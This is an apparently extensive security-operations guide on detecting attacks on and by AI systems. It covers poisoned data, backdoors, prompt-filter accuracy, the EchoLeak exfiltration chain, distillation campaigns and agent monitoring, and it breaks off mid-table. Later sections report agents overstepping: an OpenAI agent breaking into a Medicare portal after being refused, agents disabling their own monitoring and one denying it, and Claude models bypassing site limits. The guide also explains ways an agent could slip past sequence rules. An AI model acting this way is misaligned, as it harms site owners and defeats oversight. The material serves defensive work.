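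Staff can detect an altered model by comparing hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that protects log records. They calculate the file's hash when they approve the model and store the hash in a separate account. The serving machine recalculates the hash each time it loads the model, and the SIEM raises an alert if the two differ. Converting the model to another format changes the hash without changing the model's purpose, so most alerts will come from engineers who forgot to register a new version. This check can't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

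The same method works for training data, with an additional alert when any account other than the pipeline's writes to the folder. Manual corrections are the usual cause of false alarms. An attacker might also leave the approved files alone and train the model further, producing a new version that behaves differently. To catch this, analysts can look for training jobs that nobody scheduled or that use a file from outside the approved folder. Researchers' overnight experiments and jobs that restart after a crash also trigger this rule, so it works best on systems that produce models for real use, where unplanned jobs are rare.

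### Why poisoned data can pass all of these checks

These checks detect someone who goes around the approved process, but poisoned data may also come through that process. For example, the freight company might train its forecasting model partly on shipment figures that a partner sends each month. A dishonest employee at the partner could add 200 false shipments on one route to a file of 5 million rows, so that the model will overestimate demand there and the company will book trucks it doesn't need.

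A training data file containing false rows arrives on the usual day from the usual account. The pipeline writes it to the training folder and calculates a hash. The hash can later show that nobody changed the file after it arrived, but the false rows were already in it. The training job runs on schedule and produces a new model, and staff register its hash. No large file leaves the network. Every log record is accurate, and the SIEM has no data that would expose the false rows, which look like real shipments and make up 0.004% of the file.

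A planted backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A team might download a backdoored model from a public registry. Its hash matches the one the publisher listed, because the publisher's copy has the backdoor too. The model behaves normally in accuracy tests and everyday use unless an input happens to contain the trigger. No SIEM rule can detect the malicious behaviour from the model's weights.

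Checking the data and the model directly is more likely to detect these attacks. The freight company could compare each partner's figures with its own delivery records, which would expose 200 shipments that never took place. Developers can also test a downloaded model with many unusual inputs, although they can't try every trigger. Either check can send its result to the SIEM.

Monitoring records help investigators after someone notices strange behaviour. If the company has recorded which training job produced each model and exactly which files each job used, an investigator can find the month the false rows arrived, the account that delivered them and every other model trained on the same file. But if the partner sent the file in March and the planners notice the empty trucks in November, 30 days of XDR data won't cover the delivery.

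## Detecting attacks carried in prompts and documents

A SIEM has nothing to match when a training file contains false rows. An attack written into a prompt or document is easier to inspect, because the text must pass through the application before it reaches the model, and software can read it there. It is still hard to tell from the words alone whether the text is an attack.

### How a sentence becomes an alert

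Suppose a visitor to the freight company's website tells the support chatbot to ignore its rules and list other customers' deliveries. If the chatbot ran on Azure OpenAI, a prompt filter called Prompt Shields would check the message. If the filter classed the message as a jailbreak, it would either block it or let it through with a note attached. Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security product for cloud services, would use that result to raise an alert in the XDR portal. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI* (singhabhi, 2025), the alert contains the prompt, the network address, the user's details and the targeted resource's name. Defender doesn't sit between the visitor and the model, so it can't slow the chatbot down, but only the filter can stop an answer.

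Azure's content filter also grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Those grades are of little use for detecting attacks on data. A polite message asking for customer 2210's address would probably be graded safe in all four categories.

The alert becomes much more useful once the SOC can join it to other records. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) lists the fields that make this possible, including the end user's identifier and source address, but the application's developers have to pass them along with each request. The freight company's chatbot uses one key to call the model for all its visitors, so without those fields the SOC could not tell from the alerts whether forty jailbreak attempts came from one persistent visitor or forty curious ones.

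With the fields in place, an analyst can see whether the same address has set off the filter from several customer accounts, or whether the account signed in from a new country an hour earlier. The most useful join is with the database record, because if the chatbot's next lookup returns someone else's order, the attack worked and the alert should go to the top of the queue. Microsoft says Sentinel already uses common names for the user, address and application across Azure services. That saves work inside Azure, but the freight company's order lookups come from its own code, so joining them still depends on the trace identifier.

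### Microsoft's list of alerts

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* is one of the more detailed public catalogues of this kind. The February 2026 version lists 17 alerts for AI applications:

| What the alert relies on | Alerts | High severity | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, identity or volume | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Content of prompts and responses | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Use of tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

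The seven in the first row resemble the rules for stolen keys. "Access anomaly in AI resource", for example, looks for changes in the usual client software, network range or sign-in method of an application's requests. Microsoft warns that it may fire on valid requests.

One content alert, still in preview, fires when a model's responses contain a type of sensitive information that they haven't contained before. It doesn't fire on a new application until it has a baseline. The alert could catch a recipe assistant that suddenly produces bank account numbers, but it would probably miss the worst attack on the freight company's chatbot, in which the chatbot reveals another customer's delivery address. The chatbot routinely gives customers their own addresses, so another customer's address isn't a new type of information. Detecting the leak requires checking who owns the order.

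The only alert for tool use fires when an application tries to use a tool in an unexpected way. Microsoft rates it low severity. That may suit an application whose only tool looks up the weather, but for an application that can send email, the alert could be the first sign of real damage.

Microsoft assigns one severity to each type of alert, regardless of what a particular company's model can access. A jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocks and one that it detects but lets through are both rated medium, though only the second reaches the model. Microsoft staff have also published ratings that differ from the official list. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) rates the alert for ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker hides instructions in characters that people can't see but a model can read, as medium, while the official list rates it high. A SOC should therefore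 treat the ratings as a starting point, raising unblocked jailbreaks above blocked ones and tool alerts above both if the tools can move money or data.

As anas_hadidi explains, an ordinary user can innocently set off the smuggling alert by pasting text that already contained the hidden characters. The alert doesn't cover the supplier's contract with white text on a white page, because that text uses ordinary letters. Detecting it would depend on the general prompt filter.

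An outside assessment suggests that monitoring the volume of requests detects attacks better than analyzing their content. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps security products to the attack techniques in ATT&CK, rates Microsoft's detection of phishing links and leaked credentials in responses as "partial". It rates the two alerts for "wallet attacks", which run up the victim's bill, as "significant".

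The twelve alerts for agents are all in preview and cover only agents on Microsoft's Foundry Agent service. Most repeat the application alerts. One new alert fires when a tool returns a known phishing link to the agent, but no agent alert covers unusual tool use, as one of the application alerts does. In March 2025 Microsoft said that Defender scanned only text, so it would have missed instructions hidden in an image or a voice recording.

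Amazon Bedrock leaves more of the detection work to customers, who must turn on logging of guardrail results and write their own alert rules. One rule might raise an alert when the same user triggers a guardrail five times in ten minutes. These rules take effort to maintain, but they can use information that ready-made alerts lack, such as which application holds the most sensitive data.

### EchoLeak, and the records customers didn't have

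Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, that let a single email from a stranger make Copilot leak that data. They reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May, a month before the flaw was made public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers called it the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

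Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public accounts in *EchoLeak*. Their subtitle describes it as the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the only known attack was a demonstration on a real product, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed the format this one used. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically. A browser setting allowed images only from approved sites, but the attacker used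 an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service passed the details on to the attacker's server.

| Step | Record that would show it | Where the record would be |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Sender, time and full text | Customer's mail system, where it looks like ordinary business mail |
| The injection filter checks it | A verdict of "no attack" | Microsoft's service |
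| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | List of retrieved documents, and the assembled prompt | Microsoft's service, unless it exports them |
| Copilot writes the answer | Full text, including the image's address | Microsoft's service, unless it exports the text |
| The browser loads the image | A web request to a Microsoft Teams address | Customer's proxy log, with the full address only if the company decrypts web traffic |
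| The Teams service contacts the attacker | The attacker's address and the stolen details | Microsoft's network |

Reddy and Gujral don't say which Copilot logs customers could export at the time, so some customers may have had more records than the table suggests. The two records that customers could certainly keep, of the email and the web request, were the least revealing. The email had no attachment or malware. The web request went to a Microsoft address that employees' machines contact all day, and the connection to the attacker's server took place outside the customer's network.

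A company that decrypted its web traffic could have written a rule to flag requests that pass an outside address through the Teams service when nobody at the company has visited that address before, but ordinary link previews would have set it off constantly. Reddy and Gujral, in a table they describe as theoretical, rate monitoring of outbound traffic as a failure against this kind of leak. They give a better rating to strict limits on where the browser may load images from, provided the limits make no exception for a service that fetches other sites. After the flaw became public, customers could have searched old mail and proxy logs for signs of it, but for most of them the best evidence available was Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

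A company that builds its own assistant has more records. It sees every answer before the user does, so it can log the address of each link and image and raise an alert when one points outside a short approved list. It should also check for long strings of data attached to approved addresses, since EchoLeak's link began with an approved address. The freight company's chatbot has reason to link only to the company's own tracking page and perhaps to a customs office, so the rule would seldom raise a false alert. It would also work however the attacker phrased the email.

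### How accurate prompt filters are

EchoLeak got past one filter with one carefully written message. Researchers measure how often filters miss attacks by running the filters on large collections of texts labelled as attacks or harmless.

Meta's figures, as listed in *GuardNet* (2026), give the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, its small open classifier, an AUC of 0.998 on English jailbreaks. AUC is the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a test on 105,000 samples in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks. Part of the difference may come from how developers test. AUC can be as much as 8.4 percentage points higher when the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples than when developers hold back a whole dataset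 for testing.

The same test shows why a team needs to know what its filter is designed to detect. Meta's Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% of the harmful requests. A SOC that logs only Llama Guard's verdicts will learn much more about users who ask for dangerous things than about users who try to take control of the model.

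False alarms on ordinary prompts are fairly rare. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of a different set of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At the freight company's 5,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce 5 false alarms a day and 2.2% would produce 110. Most alerts could still be false, because real attacks are far rarer than harmless requests.

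A filter's false positive rate can change sharply when it reads something other than a chat message. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested filters on the harmless output of agents' tools, such as a confirmation that a password has changed. The ProtectAI v2 filter flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents. Blocking those outputs would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because one task usually involves several outputs. On a second set of tasks, it flagged 66.9%. Other filters did far better on AgentDojo, where the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0%. A team therefore can't use a low false positive rate on chat or web text to predict how a filter will behave on tool output.

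A filter's false positive rate means little without the share of attacks it catches, because a filter that flags nothing has no false positives. Several studies report both figures for the same filter on the same texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) used a hard test set in which harmless prompts contain attack-like wording. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) combined several public test sets, in which most attacks are indirect injections. *LongPIBench* (2026) hid instructions in long documents such as CVs, emails and code.

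| Filter | Texts | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, one wording of its instructions | Indirect injections and harmless prompts | 11% | 1.4% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
| Language model as judge, another wording | The same | 93% | 18.9% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
| LLM Guard | Harmless prompts with attack-like wording, and real attacks | 0% | 1% | *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* |
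| Best of the filters tested | Mixture of public test sets | 12.5% | 1% | *From Detection to Decision* |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Emails to summarise | 100% | 95% | *LongPIBench* |
| PIShield | Emails to summarise | 15% | 0% | *LongPIBench* |
| PIShield | Code to review | 87% | 0% | *LongPIBench* |

In the two rows with a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, the researchers set the threshold to produce that rate and then counted the attacks that scored above it. In the other rows, the filter ran at its own setting.

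*LongPIBench* used synthetic documents and a single type of attack for these results, which may explain why some are so extreme. Document length is another likely cause, because a filter that reads a long document in pieces can make a mistake on each one. If it wrongly flags 1% of pieces and a document has 100 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Only the judging model's instructions changed between the judge's two results. Editing those instructions in effect creates a new filter, so a team that does so should record the change and measure the filter again. The team should also test the filter on its own prompts and documents, because PIShield's detection rate was 87% on code but 15% on emails.

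Attackers who adapt to a filter can defeat many published filters. Defenders reply that a filter is one signal among several, which is a fair answer for a SOC. Unlike a filter that has to block every attack by itself, one that feeds a SIEM can miss several attempts and still help. If it catches 12.5% of attempts and a visitor tries ten variations, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. The real figure is probably lower, since a variation of a message that got through is likely to get through too. An indirect injection may also need only one email, leaving no earlier attempts to notice.

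The other signals don't have to depend on wording. A record that customer 1041 received customer 2210's order, or that an answer linked to an unknown site, is just as clear if the filter detected nothing. The highest-priority alerts should therefore be based on what the application did, and the filter's verdicts should mainly help the SOC find out who was attempting an attack and when they began.

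### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model without permission is an attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account over the entire campaigns, which a busy programmer could exceed in a week. Moonshot's alleged average was much higher, with 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account.

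The numbers were larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The report gives enough detail on three campaigns to calculate the daily load on each account.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
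| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped the average Alibaba account, along with some honest customers who run coding agents, but it would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. Even a limit of 50 a day, which would make the service useless to many paying customers, would have let Moonshot's accounts send 269,000 requests a day, about nine times what they sent.

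Reading the questions one account at a time also fails to catch copying spread across many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, added simulated copying campaigns to real chat logs. Each campaign spread about 1,640 questions a week across 50 accounts, or 33 per account, the same as typical users. Monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual questions caught the campaigns that drew on ready-made question sets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

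Copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each of those tests, and Khilar found no reliable detector when their share was 2.5% or less. A large provider could have 50 copiers among 100,000 accounts, or 0.05%. Harmless groups can also look like copiers. When Khilar simulated customers testing the model on a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm about 80% of the time.

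A simpler method compares all the questions in a period with normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can calculate how similar two questions are. They then compare a batch of 1,500 new questions with a batch of past, harmless ones:

score = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the normal batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

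The score adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches are ordinary traffic, all three averages are about the same and the score is close to zero. For example, if each average is 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If the new batch concentrates on a few topics, its questions resemble one another more and normal questions less. If the average rises to 0.5 within the new batch and falls to 0.25 between the batches, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3. The defender sets the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so no examples of attacks are needed.

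In tests by Liu and colleagues, the method had a false positive rate of 0.3%. It caught every batch made up entirely of copiers' questions, 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the questions were copiers', and 59.0% when 5% were. Khilar tried the same method on chat logs covering several months. It caught the campaign based on generated maths questions in 60% of weeks, but raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks against a target of 1%. Ordinary users' interests change over time, and Khilar's fixed thresholds failed for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues' tests could not include such change because they took their normal and test questions from the same collections. A provider that uses this method should therefore keep updating its baseline of normal traffic and expect a false positive rate above 0.3%.

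The strongest evidence in Anthropic's cases came from facts about the accounts. According to the February report, DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also used network addresses and request metadata to identify the labs. Such evidence matters most when the questions are genuine. In the Moonshot case, according to Anthropic, the requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, so their wording offered little to detect.

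Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. One proxy service, which resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of about 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together.

A smaller company that sells access to its own model can do something similar in its SIEM by grouping accounts that share a payment card, network range, sign-up day or client program, then comparing each group's total requests with a limit. Universities and large customers will set off this rule because many of their accounts share a network or a card, but the SOC can check a known customer once and record the exception.

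Restricting what a model's answers contain may work better than any alert. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers harvested around 90 to 99% less data under new methods, though the company calls the evidence early. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* attributes much of the drop to tighter limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working that copiers value most. It also reports that the safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1% and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts.

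A company that rents a model can't watch for these campaigns because it can't see other customers' accounts. But the proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, according to Anthropic. The owner of a stolen key can notice when it is used from a new network.

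## Monitoring AI agents and the tools they use

An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't trigger a rule that alerts on activity from new networks, because the agent keeps working from its usual machine with valid credentials and approved tools.

Agents also act more often than most detection rules run. An agent that makes one tool call every three seconds makes 600 calls between two runs of a half-hourly rule. Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that operators can't always see these chains of delegation. If a sub-agent shares its parent's account, the log records both agents' actions under one name. If it gets a new account, there is no history to compare its behavior with, and creating the account may set off the rule that counts new service accounts per hour, which was meant to catch attackers who create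 and delete accounts.

An agent can do damage with no attacker present. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a report by Australia's ABC News about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. Nobody had stolen a password or planted an instruction, so a rule that looks for an intruder would have found nothing. A check on ownership might have caught the removal, as it would for the freight company's chatbot, because the request came from one customer and the waiting-list place belonged to another.

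### What the six agencies ask for

The most complete official advice on monitoring agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

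Most of their monitoring advice depends on giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and block any agent or key that isn't registered. The freight company's coding agent instead works under the developers' names, so when a program opens the file that holds the cloud keys at 10:42, the log doesn't show whether the developer or the agent did it.

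If an agent has its own identity, its log records can list it in a separate field from the user, as in the chatbot's normalised record. A sub-agent's record also needs its parent's identifier. The agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted what. With that chain in the registry, the SIEM can distinguish a new sub-agent from a new account created by an attacker.

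The agencies also list what to log:

- each tool call and its result, in a form that people can read
- the information the agent retrieved
- exchanges between agents
- changes to identities and privileges, with regular audits for impersonation and misconfiguration

They would forbid agents from ever changing their own privileges, and a SOC can turn that ban directly into a detection rule. Besides logging, they recommend rules or baselines that raise an alert or pause the agent, and independent monitors that check the agent's reports against system logs. For example, if the coding agent reports that all tests passed but the machine's process log contains no test program for that hour, the report is wrong, whether because of an attack or a mistake by the model.

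The main practical obstacle, which the agencies acknowledge, is that agent logs are long and repetitive and can be loosely structured or of no use for oversight. This makes it harder to extract the meaningful signals. The agencies recommend "storage-efficient logging methods" but don't specify any. They also don't say what a baseline should contain or how long it takes to build, so a SOC that adopts the guidance still has to design the detections itself.

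### Rules on forbidden sequences

Many of an agent's steps are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged a typical case by telling a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd` and send it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step.

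On Linux that file lists the machine's user accounts, and everyday commands read it constantly to turn user numbers into names. Coding agents also fetch documentation from all over the web. Like the rule for compromised Python packages, a sequence rule for agents therefore raises an alert only when a sensitive read comes before a connection to an unfamiliar address:

1. When the agent, or any process or sub-agent that it started, opens a file on a list of sensitive files, the SIEM marks the session.
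2. While the mark lasts, the SIEM compares each outgoing connection with the addresses this agent has contacted in the past 30 days.
3. A connection to any other address raises an alert that contains both events.

Suppose the freight company's eleven coding agents together read credential files 40 times in an eight-hour day and contact 30 new addresses. Two separate rules would raise 70 alerts. If the mark lasts 10 minutes and the events are unrelated, the number of coincidences is about

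40 × 10 × 30 / (11 × 480) = 2.3 a day.

A mark that lasts an hour would give 13.6 a day. The real numbers would probably be higher, because agents tend to read settings and fetch documentation together at the start of a task. But a short mark misses an agent with hidden instructions to wait until the mark expires.

An agent could also get around the rule without waiting, by copying the key into an innocent-looking file that a later session sends. The SIEM can reduce this risk by treating any file that a marked session writes as sensitive, though this causes more false alarms. Secrets sent to an approved address are harder to catch. Cloud keys legitimately go to the cloud provider all day, and an attacker can rent storage from the same provider under the same domain. Only a gateway that inspects the request itself can identify whose storage the request is for.

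Other sequences deserve rules too.

| Sequence | What it may mean | Usual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an outside page or email, then sends, pays or deletes something the user didn't mention | Indirect prompt injection | Vague requests, such as "sort this out" |
| A site or tool refuses a request, then the agent tries another route to the same data | The agent is working around a restriction | A retry after a sign-in expires |
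| The agent finds a key in a file or web page, then uses it | Access that nobody granted | Developers who keep keys in a project's settings |
| The agent creates an account, then acts through it | An attempt to gain permissions or hide who acted | Agents whose job is to set up servers |
| The agent changes a logging setting, then continues | Concealment, or careless tidying | Planned maintenance |

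All these rules need records that share a trace identifier or a session. If a sub-agent starts a new trace, the read is in one trace and the connection in another, so the rule never joins them. The rules also detect only the forbidden combinations that someone has specified.

### Baselines for each agent

Comparing activity with a baseline can reveal behaviour that no one anticipated. For an agent, the most useful baselines cover which tools it calls, which data it reads and when it works, but how useful each one is varies greatly between agents.

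The freight company's chatbot has one tool, `find_order`, so the first call to any other tool is worth an alert. If most visitors ask about one or two orders, a session that reads 200 also stands out, even if every order belongs to the visitor. A large business customer might do this legitimately, though. The time of day is of little use because customers write at night.

The pattern is nearly reversed for the coding agent. It runs whatever programs a task needs, so new ones appear every day. But it normally works while its developer does, so a command at 3 a.m. on a laptop whose owner signed out at 6 p.m. is worth investigating, unless the developer left a long job running. The data it reads is also fairly predictable because it comes from the project's folders, so a read from the payroll folder would be easy to spot.

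The learning period is a weakness here, as it is for human users, but a company can shorten it by recording the agent's behaviour in tests before release. It should also keep a separate baseline for each version, because a supplier's model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight without any attack. If all eleven coding agents start using a new tool the morning after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if only one does so when there has been no update, the SOC should find out why.

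The number of false alarms grows with the number of agents. If the SOC monitors four measurements for each agent, and each measurement falls outside its normal range by chance on 1% of days, eleven agents produce a false alarm about every two days, and 1,000 agents produce about 40 a day.

A baseline that keeps updating also incorporates gradual changes in behavior, so they may go undetected. To catch them, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest comparing the agent's current objective with a human-approved one before it acts. An agent approved to answer delivery questions would fail this check if it planned to export the customer list, even if it had developed that plan gradually. Judging whether a plan fits an objective requires understanding language, so the check will usually rely on a second model and will make mistakes, much as prompt filters do.

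The agencies also warn that if attackers steal an agent's identity and keep to its normal behavior, detection models tuned to that behavior may not detect them until a clear anomaly appears. For example, if an attacker used the chatbot's identity to read one order at a time, the activity would look the same as the chatbot's own.

### Recording what a command did

The rules and baselines described so far rely heavily on records of tool calls, which usually come from the agent's own software. These records can correctly show that a build script succeeded but omit that it also sent a file to an unauthorized recipient. An XDR sensor on the same machine records the script's processes and connections but not the instruction that led to them, so the theft can look like a normal build.

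Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, an open-source tool, to join the two kinds of record without changing the agent's code. Like many XDR sensors on Linux, it uses eBPF. One of its eBPF programs attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the agent's prompts and the model's answers in unencrypted form. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. This program would also show the freight company which files its coding agent opens with built-in functions, because opening a file involves the operating system even when no new process starts.

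A busy machine produces far too many of these events to keep them all. AgentSight builds a family tree of processes, beginning with the agent, and discards events from any process outside it. It then links the model's words to the machine's actions in three ways:

- **Family tree.** An action by a program that the agent started, or that one of those programs started, belongs to the agent.
- **Timing.** An action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer probably follows from it.
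- **Matching text.** If the answer contains a file name, web address or command and the same text appears in the action, the two very likely belong together.

Finally, AgentSight passes the linked events to a second language model, which it instructs to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the staged theft, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from fetching the web page to sending the file. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. This addresses the agencies' complaint about unreadable logs, at least for one short task. When Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working together, 3,153 events remained after merging, too many for an analyst to read for every job. The tool also detected an agent that kept repeating a failed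 web search. Such loops matter to a SOC mainly because they cost money and can look like hijacking.

To measure how much the tool slowed the coding agent Claude Code, they ran each of three tasks three times with the tool and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
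| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, which few developers would notice. With only three runs, some of the difference could be chance, because a model's response time can easily vary by a second.

There is much less evidence on detection. Zheng and colleagues staged one attack and gave no error rates. Many legitimate build scripts download files and contact unfamiliar servers, and the study doesn't show how many of them the second model would flag. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, including the hidden prompt that fooled the first agent, and the same page could include instructions for the monitor. A sequence rule is cruder, but it wouldn't follow those instructions.

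Recording on the machine misses some activity. If an agent creates a scheduled task, the system's scheduler starts the program outside the agent's process tree and long after the model's answer, so the rule on new scheduled tasks is still needed. If the agent uses a tool on someone else's server, the local sensor records the request but not what the server does with it. A program with its own built-in copy of an encryption library may need a separate probe. AgentSight's version of the method is for Linux, so developers with Macs would need another sensor.

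An agent with administrator rights might also switch the sensor off. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. The sensor should therefore run under an account the agent can't use and send its records straight to the append-only storage described earlier.

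A company can begin without AgentSight because most XDR sensors already record which process started which. An analyst can search for every process descended from the coding agent and compare the results with the agent's own log of tool calls. The freight company could do this on all eleven laptops.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026 two AI developers disclosed that their own agents had acted improperly on other people's websites. No outside attacker was involved in the cases below, so they are a fair test of whether monitoring can catch an agent that oversteps on its own.

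| | Medicare portal, Australia | Police tip site, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| Developer found it | OpenAI, by 12 August (up to 54 days later) | Anthropic, on 28 September (72 days later) |
| Developer told the site's owner | 10 September (83 days after the action) | 7 October (81 days after the action) |
| Developer's record | Stored records of the run | Transcript of the run |
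| What the site's owner had noticed | No sign that anyone had noticed | The site had marked the tip as spam |

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the Australian incidents occurred during the company's internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the worst of them from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes statistics.

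The Medicare web portal refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent then found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

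After its agents attacked Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and other platforms in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. During that review, its staff found the breach, the record of which had been in storage for up to 54 days without any rule flagging it.

The breach closely matched the sequence "refused, then tried another route", so a rule for that sequence could have raised an alert that night. However, a rule that wrongly fired on one run in a million would raise 1,000 false alerts for every billion runs. OpenAI could cut that number by limiting the rule to runs that reach real outside websites. A baseline would have helped less, because an agent that researches a different subject in every run has no usual set of sites.

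Process-level recording on OpenAI's machines would have shown requests to a government website, but the commands ran on the portal's server, so the sensor needed to be there. An XDR rule for web servers can raise an alert when the web service starts a command line or writes a file to a folder it doesn't normally use. The rule works the same whether the visitor is a person or an agent. However, the portal was a legacy system, and current sensors often don't support old software.

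The government's own detection evidently failed, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email and called it "not super-sophisticated" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

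OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia has a security operations centre (SOC) that works around the clock, but its staff first saw the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. As more developers report their agents' behaviour after the fact, a SOC should have new messages in that kind of inbox raise an alert at once.

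### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a wider set of incidents into four kinds. The company says the incidents it found had minimal real-world impact. The details in the table come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the last column lists the signal that seems most likely to reveal each one.

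| Kind of action | What a Claude model did | Most promising signal |
|---|---|---|
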